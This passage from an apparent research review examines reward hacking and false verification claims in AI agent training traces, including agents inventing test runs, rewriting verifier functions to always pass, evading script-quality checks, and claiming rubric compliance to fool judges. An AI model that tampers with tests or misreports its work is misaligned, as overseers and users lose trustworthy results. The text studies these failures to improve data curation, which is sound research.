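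Agents misreported the outcome of a check in 21 claims in the set (6.2%). In another 13 (3.8%), they misreported whether or when they had done something, which was not always a test. In many of the other cases, the agent had made real edits and run real checks. However, the sample favours errors that users notice, and a user who reads that the tests pass and then finds that the program works has little reason to ask whether the agent ran them. Invented test runs are therefore probably more common than these shares suggest.

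*AgentSWE* checked the final reports of coding agents that built or modified other agents against the coding agents' own logs, files and test feedback. These records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on agents built from scratch and 3 of 19 on agents tuned towards a target. All nine of the contradicted reports claimed completion, and the audit found no contradictions in reports that admitted partial failure. Of 33 existing agents that the coding agents had extended, 13 also reported outcomes at run time that their own logs or state contradicted.

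Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied agents writing finite element code, which engineers use to simulate how structures deform. The agents could write and run their own tests before submitting, but some changed their code after testing and submitted the new version unchecked. These late edits were one of six weaknesses the researchers identified in the agents' own checking. They examined 249 runs in which the submitted code failed an independent evaluation. Three language models labelled each run, and a fourth settled the 145 cases in which the three disagreed. One of the two agent frameworks accepted a submission as long as the latest program had run without an error, so an agent could test one version and submit another.

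An agent that made a late edit might still have described its testing accurately. The study sampled only failed runs, so it gives no rate for agents in general. Weak tests were the most common problem. The tests covered too little in 73.1% of the failed runs, and in 28.5% they shared an error with the code they were supposed to check. In such runs, an agent's claim to have tested its code would be true but would give little reason to trust the result.

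A much smaller audit, *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), re-checked ten claims of code fixes from one live multi-agent system. It looked for the code named in each claim and for a place where the program called that code. Four claims failed, most often because the agent had given the wrong location for the fix.

### Counting false claims of verification

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct count of verification claims. They took repair tasks that agents could solve and broke the environment, for example by making the source files read-only. In one experiment, Qwen3-Coder-30B attempted 102 tasks under each of five such faults, for 510 runs in each of two set-ups. The base set-up had ordinary tools and a way to ask for help. The other added a monitor that reminded the agent of the evidence that it was blocked and offered a template for a help request. If the agent asked for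 help, a script repaired the environment once and the agent continued. The model also attempted 149 tasks with nothing broken.

The table shows how many runs ended with `verified=true` without a relevant check of the final files.

| Runs | Base set-up | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Broken environment, before any repair | 13 of 510 (2.5%) | 5 of 510 (1.0%) |
| Broken environment, whole run including work after a repair | 22 of 510 (4.3%) | 32 of 510 (6.3%) |
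| Nothing broken | 14 of 149 (9.4%) | 13 of 149 (8.7%) |

Before any repair, there were fewer unsupported claims with reminders (p = 0.035). Over the whole run, there were more, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.156). Chen and colleagues did not adjust either test for multiple comparisons, and they conclude that the results do not show a reduction for the complete system. The reversal may have occurred because 217 runs with reminders continued after a repair, compared with 83 in the base set-up, and each of these runs included a second opportunity to claim verification.

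The rate of false claims was highest when nothing was broken. A blocked agent has an obvious reason to mark its work as unverified, and in the researchers' main experiment Qwen3-Coder-30B ended 96.5% of its runs under lasting faults with `verified=false`. On an ordinary task, no fault prompts it to admit that it skipped a check. Ordinary tasks are probably the better guide for trace collections, although 14 cases from one model give only a rough rate. The denominators also include runs with no claim of verification, so the share of false claims among positive claims would be higher.

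These counts depend on a weak review. A single AI assistant, OpenAI's Codex, read the 252 runs in the review queue with access to the aggregate results. Chen and colleagues state that this was not an independent, blinded human study. A bigger problem with their main experiment is that the audit left unresolved 5,620 of the 5,674 positive claims of verification that eight models produced. It found 37 claims supported and 17 contradicted, so the contradicted share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.35%.

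An automatic detector could make larger audits possible. Yang and colleagues built one, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. FaithDetector receives a report and the record that precedes it, picks out the checkable claims, and compares each with the record, guided by the error patterns from their study. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked it only to find unfaithful claims.

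| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 (accuracy score averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims) | 93.06% | 80.42% |

In one report, the agent said a list had infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this error, which the baseline missed. FaithDetector also raised a false alarm about a file that a successful installation normally creates, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The test excluded claims that the human annotators could not settle, so the detector's accuracy is unknown for an audit like Chen and colleagues', where nearly all claims remained unresolved.

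### A student that learned to claim compliance

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small student models to answer health and science questions. These questions have no test suite, so the researchers graded answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. The language model Qwen3-32B decided which criteria an answer met. The reward was the total weight of those criteria divided by the total positive weight in the rubric.

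The experiment compared two ways of preparing a student for reinforcement learning. In one, the teacher saw the question and the rubric and wrote full answers, under instructions to maximise its score but not mention the rubric. The student then trained on these answers by SFT without seeing the rubric.

The other method was on-policy distillation. Here the student writes its own answers, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at each point. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

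$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,r}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, r, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the question, $r$ the rubric, $y$ the student's answer and $y_{<t}$ the part of that answer written before token $t$. The teacher's and student's next-token probabilities are $p_T$ and $p_\theta$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. SFT trains the student to reproduce the teacher's complete answers, while on-policy distillation trains it to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on text the student wrote itself, including its mistakes.

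Both students then went through reinforcement learning with the rubric as the reward. Wang and colleagues searched the students' answers to a set of science questions at step 600 for phrases that mentioned the rubric or vouched for the answer's own correctness, structure or length. Such phrases appeared in 75.2% of the SFT student's answers and 1.7% of the other student's. One task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. The SFT student wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. The other student wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

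The researchers then regraded the flagged answers with the same judge, telling it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion. The SFT student's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other student's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The new instructions alone lowered the SFT student's score to 0.422, and a further check that the quoted passages existed and had real content lowered it to 0.404.

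The original judge also gave full marks to all eight of the SFT student's sampled answers on 41.2% of questions, so the rubric score there did not reward a real derivation any more than a claim to have written one.

This is strong evidence that the preparation before reinforcement learning can affect how often a student makes empty claims, but weaker evidence that the student copied them from its teacher. Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers contained claims of compliance, which the student learned and reinforcement learning then amplified. But they do not report how often the claims appeared after SFT alone, and their hacking comparison does not include a student that skipped both kinds of preparation. The two students also differed in other ways, since on-policy distillation trains on different text and left the student's outputs more varied.

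In a second run, the researchers asked the teacher for a complete answer, without telling it to maximise the score. After SFT and reinforcement learning, the student increasingly wrote outlines of answers, with instructions such as "Provide a quantitative example" in place of the example. A rule for spotting such outlines flagged 42.6% of its answers, and regrading cut its average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Changing the teacher's instructions therefore changed the form of the empty content but did not remove it.

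The size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. On separate test questions, Wang and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, and instructed it to ignore empty claims. The gap between the 7-billion-parameter students was far smaller in this test, with scores of 0.815 after SFT and reinforcement learning and 0.829 after on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning.

### How far this carries over to "all tests pass"

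The nearest coding equivalent is a system in which a language model reads the agent's closing report and helps set the reward. In that system, "all tests pass" could have the same effect as "the response meets the rubric criteria". Yang and colleagues describe a related case, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learning to predict what tools would return began adding assurances of success to its predictions. This raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. Some judges are harder to fool, and Yang and colleagues also cite a test in which a GPT-4 judge preferred a fixed persuasive answer, with no information about the task, in less than 1% of comparisons.

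When the reward comes only from running tests, a false claim of testing adds no reward. Reinforcement learning then does not directly make such claims more common, so the rise to 75.2% should not be expected to carry over. But this reward does not discourage them either. When an attempt passes, all of it gets a positive advantage, including the closing report, so a student that solves most of its tasks may have its claims of testing reinforced whether or not it ran the tests.

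### Why imitation could teach the claim without the act

The argument that students can inherit false testing claims through SFT alone is based on reasoning about the training loss rather than on an experiment. A small student could learn to write a closing report such as "I ran the full test suite; both tests pass" well before it learns to test its code. The report is short, predictable and easy to imitate, while useful testing requires the student to choose a relevant check, run it at the right time and understand the result.

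A student could learn to claim tests it never ran even if every report in the training set were true. Suppose 98 of 100 traces end with "all tests pass", each time after the tests ran and passed. One student learns to write the sentence only after seeing a passing result, while another learns to write it at the end of every task. Their predictions differ only on the other two traces, so training would only weakly favor the first. The difference would matter later, if a student skipped the tests or ran out of time, because the second would still report that they passed. But the passing result is usually close to the report in the trace, and a pretrained model may already understand how the two are connected, so the habit might not form.

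Masking tool outputs keeps the student from learning to write fake test results such as "2 passed". But the student still trains on the closing report, and the loss does not depend on whether that report matches the test result.

The student may also lack the teacher's tools. A teacher with a command line can truthfully write that it ran a program. If developers turn its traces into plain text, or users run the student in an ordinary chat window, the student can repeat that claim but cannot run the program. The equivalent phrase in mathematics is "let me check this", but there the check is itself written text, so the student trains on the calculation as well as the announcement. It could still learn to announce a check and confirm its answer without recalculating anything, and a reader could detect that from the trace alone.

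Researchers could test directly whether students learn to make unsupported claims of testing by imitating the closing reports in traces. They would train two students on the same traces, but remove the reports for one of them. Both students would then attempt new tasks, some without access to a test runner, and write reports. If the student trained on the reports made more unsupported claims, imitation would be the likely cause.

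## What selecting traces by passing tests keeps and removes

Keeping only the traces that pass their tests removes failed attempts, but it reduces the share of hacks only if hacks fail more often than other attempts. In the published figures, the difference is usually small, and some hacks pass more often than average. Selection can therefore leave the share of hacks almost unchanged or raise it, especially on hard tasks, where few honest attempts pass. It also keeps traces with false reports of testing when the code works, and discards honest work when the tests reject correct solutions.

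### The share of hacks after selection

Bayes' theorem gives the share of hacks among the traces that pass:

$$P(\text{hack} \mid \text{pass}) = P(\text{hack}) \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{hack})}{P(\text{pass})}$$

Here $P(\text{hack})$ is the share of hacks before selection, $P(\text{pass} \mid \text{hack})$ is the pass rate of hacks, and $P(\text{pass})$ is the pass rate of all attempts. Selection multiplies the share of hacks by $P(\text{pass} \mid \text{hack}) / P(\text{pass})$. If hacks pass as often as everything else, this ratio is 1 and the share stays the same. For selection to cut the share to a tenth of its original value, hacks would have to pass at a tenth of the overall rate.

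Whether selecting traces by passing tests removes hacks depends on what counts as a hack. Khalifa and colleagues' Countdown-Code defines a hack as a trace that passes without solving the puzzle, so selection keeps every hack and can only raise the share of hacks among the traces. If the definition also includes failed attempts to cheat, selection removes those attempts.

The Qwen Team's review of Qwen-Turbo's training attempts reports how often each of seven behaviours occurred, how often attempts with that behaviour passed, and how often all attempts passed. For example, 4.32% of attempts retrieved the solution, and 72.34% of these passed, compared with 59.99% of all attempts. Attempts that retrieved the solution therefore make up 4.32% × 72.34 / 59.99, or 5.2%, of passing attempts.

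| Behaviour | Share of all attempts | Multiplied by | Share of passing attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution artifact retrieval | 4.32% | 1.21 | 5.2% |
| External fix lookup | 7.03% | 1.03 | 7.2% |
| Repository-history mining | 21.11% | 0.94 | 19.9% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | 8.78% | 0.94 | 8.3% |
| Visible-test overfitting | 30.00% | 0.86 | 25.8% |
| Test-oracle tampering | 3.69% | 0.79 | 2.9% |
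| Evaluation-harness tampering | 8.25% | 0.69 | 5.7% |

Selection discards 40% of the attempts, but visible-test overfitting falls only from 30.0% to 25.8% and test-oracle tampering from 3.7% to 2.9%. These categories include some legitimate work, so if the real hacks in a category pass more often than the harmless cases, selection removes fewer hacks than the table suggests.

The same calculation works for the version of Qwen-Turbo trained with reinforcement learning but without a behaviour monitor. According to *The Verification Horizon*, the monitor's rules flagged 30.6% of all that model's attempts on SWE-bench Pro. Among the passing attempts, the share was 38.1%. The increase was much smaller on the two benchmarks where the model passed more often: from 51.5% to 53.1% on SWE-bench Verified and from 31.2% to 31.9% on SWE-bench Multilingual.

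### An invented example with easy and hard tasks

To illustrate the effect of difficulty with made-up numbers, suppose a builder has 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and the teacher attempts each task 16 times. On easy tasks, 1% of attempts are hacks, and honest attempts pass 80% of the time. On hard tasks, 6% of attempts are hacks, and honest attempts pass only 4% of the time. Hacks pass 90% of the time on both.

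| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Hacks | 16 | 96 | 112 |
| Hacks that pass | 14.4 | 86.4 | 100.8 |
| Honest attempts | 1,584 | 1,504 | 3,088 |
| Honest attempts that pass | 1,267.2 | 60.2 | 1,327.4 |
| All passing traces | 1,281.6 | 146.6 | 1,428.2 |
| Hacks as a share of passing traces | 1.1% | 59.0% | 7.1% |

Hacks make up 3.5% of the attempts before selection and about 7% of all passing traces. Most of the hacks that pass come from the hard tasks. That 7% is so low only because the easy tasks contribute almost nine times as many passing traces as the hard ones.

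A builder who wants a varied collection may keep just one passing trace per task, chosen at random. This removes most of the easy traces:

1. An attempt at a hard task passes with probability 146.6 / 1,600, or 0.0916.
2. All 16 attempts fail with probability (1 − 0.0916)¹⁶, or about 0.215, so about 78.5 of the 100 hard tasks yield a trace.
3. Of those 78.5 traces, 59.0% are hacks, which makes about 46.3.
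4. Practically all 100 easy tasks yield a trace, and about 1.1 of these are hacks.
5. Hacks therefore make up (46.3 + 1.1) / 178.5 of the collection, or about 27%.

The share of hacks among the selected traces rises with more sampling, from 7% with one attempt per task to 15% with 4 attempts and 30% with 64, because the extra attempts mostly add traces from hard tasks that no earlier attempt had passed.

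The assumed 90% pass rate for hacks is high. If hacks passed only 45% of the time, they would make up 3.7% of all passing traces, hardly more than the 3.5% before selection. But their share on the hard tasks would still rise from 6% to 42%, and with one trace kept per task, they would make up 17% of the collection.

The Qwen Team's figures also combine tasks of different difficulty. If tampering with the test settings happened mostly on tasks where honest attempts almost always failed, selecting traces that passed could have raised the share of traces with tampering on those tasks while lowering it overall.

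### What each check can catch

How often a hack passes depends on the check. The table shows whether a builder would keep or remove a trace containing each kind of hack. "Restored files" means the grader puts back its own copies of the visible tests before running them. Answer matching is the check for mathematics.

| Hack | Visible tests | Restored files | Hidden tests | Answer matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
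| Special-casing | Kept | Kept | Removed if a test uses an input the code does not cover | No test inputs to target |
| Weakened or skipped test | Kept | Removed if the code is still wrong | Removed if a test covers the fault | No tests to edit |
| Overridden verifier | Kept | Removed if the code is still wrong and the grader also restores the script | Removed if the grader uses its own script and a test covers the fault | No script to edit |
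| Looked-up solution | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| False report of testing | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Right result by wrong steps | Kept | Kept | Removed only if the code fails a test | Kept |

Hidden tests are the best of these checks against special-casing, but they catch it only when they use inputs outside the special case. The special-cased `median` function returns 2.5 for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 in any order, so it passes a hidden test on `[3, 1, 2, 4]` but fails one on `[10, 20]`.

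If a model weakens an assertion to accept a function that returns 3 instead of 2.5, the function will fail once the grader restores the original test files. But the grader has to restore everything the tests depend on. When Gemini 3.5 Flash put a replacement implementation into the test configuration, restoring only the test files would have left it in place.

A trace that contains tampering can also pass the restored tests. Suppose the teacher weakens the assertion, then corrects the function. The final code passes the original test, so the builder keeps the whole trace, and the student trains on both the edit to the assertion and the repair.

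None of the four checks in the table removes traces with looked-up solutions or false reports, because the checks apply only to the result. In many repository tasks, the hidden tests come from the same pull request as the published fix, so a copied fix is especially likely to pass them.

### Wrong patches that pass and correct ones that fail

Many wrong patches pass hidden tests without any cheating. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built from GitHub issues. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters attempted each of 512 tasks eight times. It could read the issue but not the tests, and it produced 1,854 distinct patches that passed.

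Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, judged each patch. The researchers counted a patch as wrong only if both judges called it incorrect and a test script confirmed the error. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the reference fix, but a different output on the patch. By this standard, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong. Another 37.3% were undetermined, and both models labelled the remaining 36.6% correct.

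The 26.1% includes only patches that broke something that used to work, so it leaves out incomplete fixes. But when two of the researchers reviewed 15 of the confirmed errors without knowing the verdicts, one judged 10 incorrect and the other 12. The true share of wrong patches could therefore be higher or lower than 26.1%, though it is clearly not small.

Most of these errors look like ordinary bugs. In one, a patch to the data library pandas passed every test but ignored an argument called `into`. The figure therefore measures errors the tests miss, and a rate of deliberate hacking would be much lower. It still matters for hacks, because code written only to satisfy the tests can pass through the same gaps as an accidental bug.

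Wrong patches made up 19% to 36% of the passing patches at every level of difficulty, so they were not concentrated on hard tasks, even though the invented example might suggest they would be. Of the 432 tasks with a passing patch, 224 had at least one that was wrong. A missing test can let a mistake through as readily on an easy task as on a hard one. Counting only distinct patches may also raise the share of wrong patches on easy tasks, if many of the correct ones are identical.

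Zhang and colleagues then turned their test scripts into 493 new tests for 143 of the 512 tasks. The new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample from training. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning with and without the new tests, using three random seeds for each, and found no detectable difference in success rate on new tasks. On 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the rate was 62.6% in both cases. On SWE-bench Pro, it was 57.3% with the new tests and 56.2% without, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

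This is weak evidence that false positives are harmless. The new tests left three-quarters of them in place. The benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, so we can't tell from the final scores whether the model wrote fewer wrong patches. Adding the new tests also changed the model's behaviour on the training tasks very little. In the two runs the researchers compared, it passed those tests only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than a model trained without them. The experiment also used reinforcement learning, not imitation of a fixed set of traces.

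The audit found that tests rejecting reasonable fixes were even more common. Of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks, 55% had at least one such test. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had one, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Selecting traces by these tests discards honest ones, so fewer traces pass overall and any hack that still passes makes up a larger share of those kept.

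One issue asked for a warning that a pandas feature was being phased out, without specifying the wording. The hidden test required the exact sentence from the published fix. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. Four of the others failed only that test. Selecting by test result would discard those four, and a teacher that remembered the published fix or looked it up would have a clear advantage.

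In one task from the moto library, the test required a second function that the issue didn't include. During training, 30 of 40 attempts met the issue's requirements but received no reward. The only rewarded attempt went beyond the issue. When Zhang and colleagues repaired or removed flawed tasks like this one, the trained models scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks.

### Correct patches from poor work

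A trace can also reach a correct patch through a process that few builders would want a student to copy. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied 1,136 passing traces from eight commercial models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They labelled each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping, then merged other passing traces for the same task into a graph of known routes to a solution. They scored each trace on how well it matched these routes and how orderly its work was.

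Of the traces, 122 (10.7%) were classified as "Lucky Passes", in which the model typically repeated failed edits, undid its own progress or skipped verification. Another 69.1% were classified as solid but imperfect, and 20.2% as ideal.

| Kind of Lucky Pass | Traces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated trial and error | 42 | 34.4% |
| Partial fix that the tests accepted | 41 | 33.6% |
| Short attempt with no verification | 19 | 15.6% |
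| Unusual but valid approach | 15 | 12.3% |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 | 4.1% |

Few of these descriptions imply a test hack. Trial and error is inefficient but legitimate, and the unusual approaches may be good. The partial fixes are closer to the wrong patches in SWE-Gym. The 19 unverified attempts matter most for false reports, because any final claim in them that the tests had passed would have been unsupported.

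The share of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% of passing traces for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. A teacher's pass rate was a poor predictor of this share. Claude Opus 4.6 had the third-highest pass rate of the eight models, 77.3%, but 18.7% of its passes were Lucky Passes, and it produced a disproportionate number of the short, unverified Lucky Passes.

The method could also miss hacks that many agents share. The graph consists of passing traces, so a shortcut that several of them took becomes a known route, and Sahoo and colleagues do not count steps on known routes as waste. If most passing traces for a task searched the project's history for the published fix, another trace that did so would look normal. The 10.7% therefore measures disorderly work and can't be used as a rate of cheating.

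### Tests that an agent wrote

Builders increasingly have agents write the tests as well as the solutions. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), one agent writes a test suite from the task description and the files in the workspace. A teacher then attempts the task, for up to four hours and 500 turns, and the builders accept the trace only if every test passes on the final files. The reliability of the accepted traces therefore depends on how good the agent's tests are.

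*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of six open models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes an agent that converted pull requests into coding tasks and wrote a checking script for each. The team accepted a script only if it failed on the original code and passed after the reference fix. In early runs, the agent often wrote scripts that ran no real tests and simply exited with the code for success.

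A script that always succeeds should be rejected, since it also passes on the original code. But a script can fail on the original code, pass with the reference fix, and still test nothing about the program's behaviour. For instance, it could succeed whenever a file from the reference fix exists, so a teacher could pass just by creating a file with the right name.

The team added pattern checks for several such tricks:

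- checking only that the files in the fix exist
- searching for text from the reference fix
- using the list of changed lines as the test
- running the tests but ignoring whether they passed

The agent got around these checks with custom commands and scripts embedded in other scripts. The team then added a language model that reads each checking script and its execution record to confirm that the script runs a recognised testing tool, and that the result comes from real assertions and differs between the original and the repaired code. About 64,000 tasks passed validation, and the team ran reinforcement learning on the 38,000 that it rated highest.

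A test script that accepts everything passes hacks and honest attempts at the same rate, so selection leaves the share of hacks unchanged. A script that checks for a file raises the share of hacks if hacks create the file more reliably than honest attempts do. In either case, the dataset builder would see a high pass rate and might conclude that the teacher was good at the tasks.

Some collections involve little or no selection by tests. The K2 Team used 2.3 million other coding traces in an intermediate stage of training without verifying their solutions. The team tried to limit errors by controlling task difficulty. In a smaller collection, a main agent could assign parts of a task to helper agents. A helper's trace counted as correct if the main agent's final result passed, whether or not the helper's own work was sound. Of the 3,041 traces in that collection, 1,074 came from attempts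 without a passing result.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Builders of mathematics collections face a similar problem because they usually select solutions by the final answer alone (*Beyond Rejection Sampling*, 2026). In an example from *The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a model got a wrong result of 4.7619% and then rounded it to 5%. A builder would keep that solution because 5% was the stored answer.

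Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, measured how often this happens with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that developers have used as teachers. They collected solutions to 146 competition problems with definite answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked the reasoning in three rounds, with a different reviewer each time. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps.

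| Source of problems | Right answers | Sound reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 52 of 59 | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 13 of 31 | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training collection | 52 of 56 | 57.7% |
| All | 117 of 146 | 49.6% |

Only about half of the correct answers had sound reasoning. On the OpenMathReasoning problems, 42.3% of the correct answers had flawed reasoning. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 57.7%, but the results show that 57.7% is the share with sound reasoning.

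Before the answer check, 88 of the 146 solutions (60.3%) had unsound reasoning. The check removed 29 solutions, all of them unsound, but 59 of the remaining 117 were also unsound, so the unsound share fell only to 50.4%.

The reviewers applied a strict standard, and not every failure was a trick. Their categories included calculation errors, circular arguments and mistakes with inequalities, as well as guessing, such as trying small cases, spotting a pattern and stating it as the general answer. Guessing is the closest of these to a test hack because it gets the right answer without the derivation, although a model may guess because it cannot find a proof. The standard is especially hard to meet on International Olympiad problems, where a correct answer is often much easier to find than a proof of it.

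Some errors in a long reasoning trace also have no effect on the final argument. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which earlier steps each step relied on and found that 79.6% of erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer. Many belonged to approaches the model tried and abandoned. Another 6.0% contributed to a final answer that was still correct. The answer check keeps traces with either kind of error when the answer is right, but an abandoned error followed by a correction is a much better example for a student than an error that the answer depends on.

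As with test hacks, hard problems appear to be worse. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, apply the selection formula to wrong solutions. If a model solves a problem correctly with probability $\alpha$, and the check accepts a wrong solution with probability $\epsilon$, the share of wrong solutions among those that pass is:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}$$

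Suppose the check accepts 5% of wrong solutions. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time, only about 1% of its passing solutions are wrong. If it solves the problem 4% of the time, about 55% of them are wrong. The formula assumes that the check accepts every correct solution and that $\epsilon$ is the same for every problem, which is unlikely to be exactly true. For example, guessing the answer is much easier when it is a small whole number.

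The researchers tested the prediction by grouping problems by how many attempts it took to get both a passing and a failing solution. Human experts and two language models then judged a random sample of the passing solutions.

| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% wrong | 35.0% wrong | 49.0% wrong |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 11.8% wrong | 18.4% wrong | 24.4% wrong |
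| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% wrong | 9.5% wrong | 12.6% wrong |

All three judges found more wrong solutions on the problems that took longer. In SWE-Gym, by contrast, wrong patches were common at every level of difficulty. The language models found only about a quarter to a half as many errors as the experts, so a builder who relied on one of them would underestimate how many solutions were wrong.

The teacher's own training may add to the problem. Zimmer and colleagues compared small models that imitated a teacher's solutions with models trained by reinforcement learning on the final answer alone. On one set of problems, the imitating model got 27.0% of the answers right and reasoned validly on 24.7%, according to a language-model judge. Reinforcement learning raised right answers to 34.8% but valid reasoning only to 27.5%, so the gap between the two grew from 2.4 to 7.3 points. In the two other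 settings, it grew from 3.8 to 5.9 points and from 10.1 to 11.9. Most reasoning teachers have been trained with this kind of reinforcement learning, and an answer check can't detect when they reach a right answer through invalid reasoning.

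## Students trained on traces that contain hacks

A small share of hacks in a training set can be enough to make a student hack later, even if it rarely hacks right after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the most direct experiment, Khalifa and colleagues trained students on traces of which about 1.2% contained a hack. The students almost never hacked after SFT, but reinforcement learning then pushed the hack rate of two of the six above 96%. When they removed the hacks from the training set and repeated the procedure with one of those two students, its hack rate stayed near zero.

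Other researchers have trained students on sets made mostly or entirely of hacks. These students also hacked on unfamiliar tasks, but the results are a poor guide to the effect of training on sets that contain only 1% hacks.

### The Countdown-Code experiment

In the Countdown puzzle, the model writes its expression in `solution.py`, next to the numbers and the target. A function in `test.py` then makes three checks:

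1. The expression uses each given number exactly once.
2. It contains only digits, arithmetic signs, brackets, decimal points and spaces.
3. Its value is within 0.00001 of the target.

The exact true reward applies to the original puzzle, whatever the model has done to the files, and costs almost nothing to compute.

The prompt contains both files and states that the model will get a reward only if the test passes and the format is right. The model has one reply and must return both files in full, so even a reply without a hack includes a copy of the test file. A hack needs only a small change to that copy. Tampering takes more effort in most repository work, where an agent has to find and open the test file first.

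Khalifa and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini as the teacher and did not ask it to hack. In some of its roughly 16,000 traces, it failed to find an expression and instead rewrote the verifying function, for example to always return `True`. They kept only the traces that passed the test, as most builders would. Of the 15,599 traces that remained, about 1.2% (roughly 187) were hacks.

The students were Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on the traces for five epochs (passes through the data), then used reinforcement learning for five epochs on 4,000 new puzzles, with eight attempts per puzzle. The reward combined the proxy reward with a basic reward for correct formatting. The researchers used the true reward only for measurement.

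### Rare after imitation, common after reinforcement learning

Khalifa and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning on eight models without SFT. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, although the loophole was available throughout. The researchers then trained those six on the o4-mini traces and ran reinforcement learning again.

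| Student | Hacking after SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Over 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | Over 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Under 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | Under 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | No sustained hacking |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Near zero |

All six began reinforcement learning with a hack rate near zero. In the susceptible students, hacking typically appeared within about 100 steps, though it took longer in the Qwen3 models. The 96% figure comes from the final evaluation. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it also depends on greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. With random sampling, the rate was 85.0%.

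A developer who tested these students after SFT would have seen almost nothing wrong. Imitation would produce roughly this result, since a student that reproduced the frequencies in its data would hack on about 1.2% of puzzles. But reinforcement learning can strengthen a behavior that appears only a few times. Each step covers 32 puzzles with eight attempts each, or 256 attempts, so a student that hacked once in every 1,000 attempts would produce about 26 hacks over 100 steps, even if its rate never rose.

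The rate rises because GRPO gives a hack an advantage of about +2.6 when the other seven attempts at a puzzle fail (leaving out the formatting reward). If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from them.

Easy puzzles do not discourage hacking. If seven attempts solve the puzzle and the eighth hacks, all eight pass and every advantage is again zero. A working hack passes every time, while honest attempts sometimes fail, so training reinforces the hack whenever its group also contains an honest failure. This could explain why some students in Khalifa and colleagues' study stopped solving puzzles they had been able to solve. Others turned to hacking once their true reward stopped improving.

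Claims of compliance also became steadily more common in the rubric experiment by Wang and colleagues as the SFT student went through reinforcement learning.

Llama-3.1-8B is the most puzzling exception. It was trained on the same hacks as Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size, and had the same opportunity to hack, but it hardly ever did. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in the models' earlier training may be responsible, but they did not test this. Perhaps Llama-3.1-8B learned so little from the hacks that it almost never produced one during reinforcement learning.

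### Removing the hacks before training

The results so far have another possible explanation. SFT on 15,599 traces trains a student, among other things, to return two valid files, reason in the teacher's style and solve arithmetic puzzles better. Any of these changes might make a hack easier to find by chance later, even if none of the traces contained one. For example, a student that often returns broken files will rarely tamper with one successfully.

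Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the filtered set, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on what remained, and ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest in any version of the experiment.

The strongest evidence in the study is the comparison between the two students. They started from the same model, learned from the same teacher and went through the same reinforcement learning with the same loophole. Only about 187 of their 15,599 SFT traces differed. If SFT in general had caused the later hacking, the student with clean data would have hacked too.

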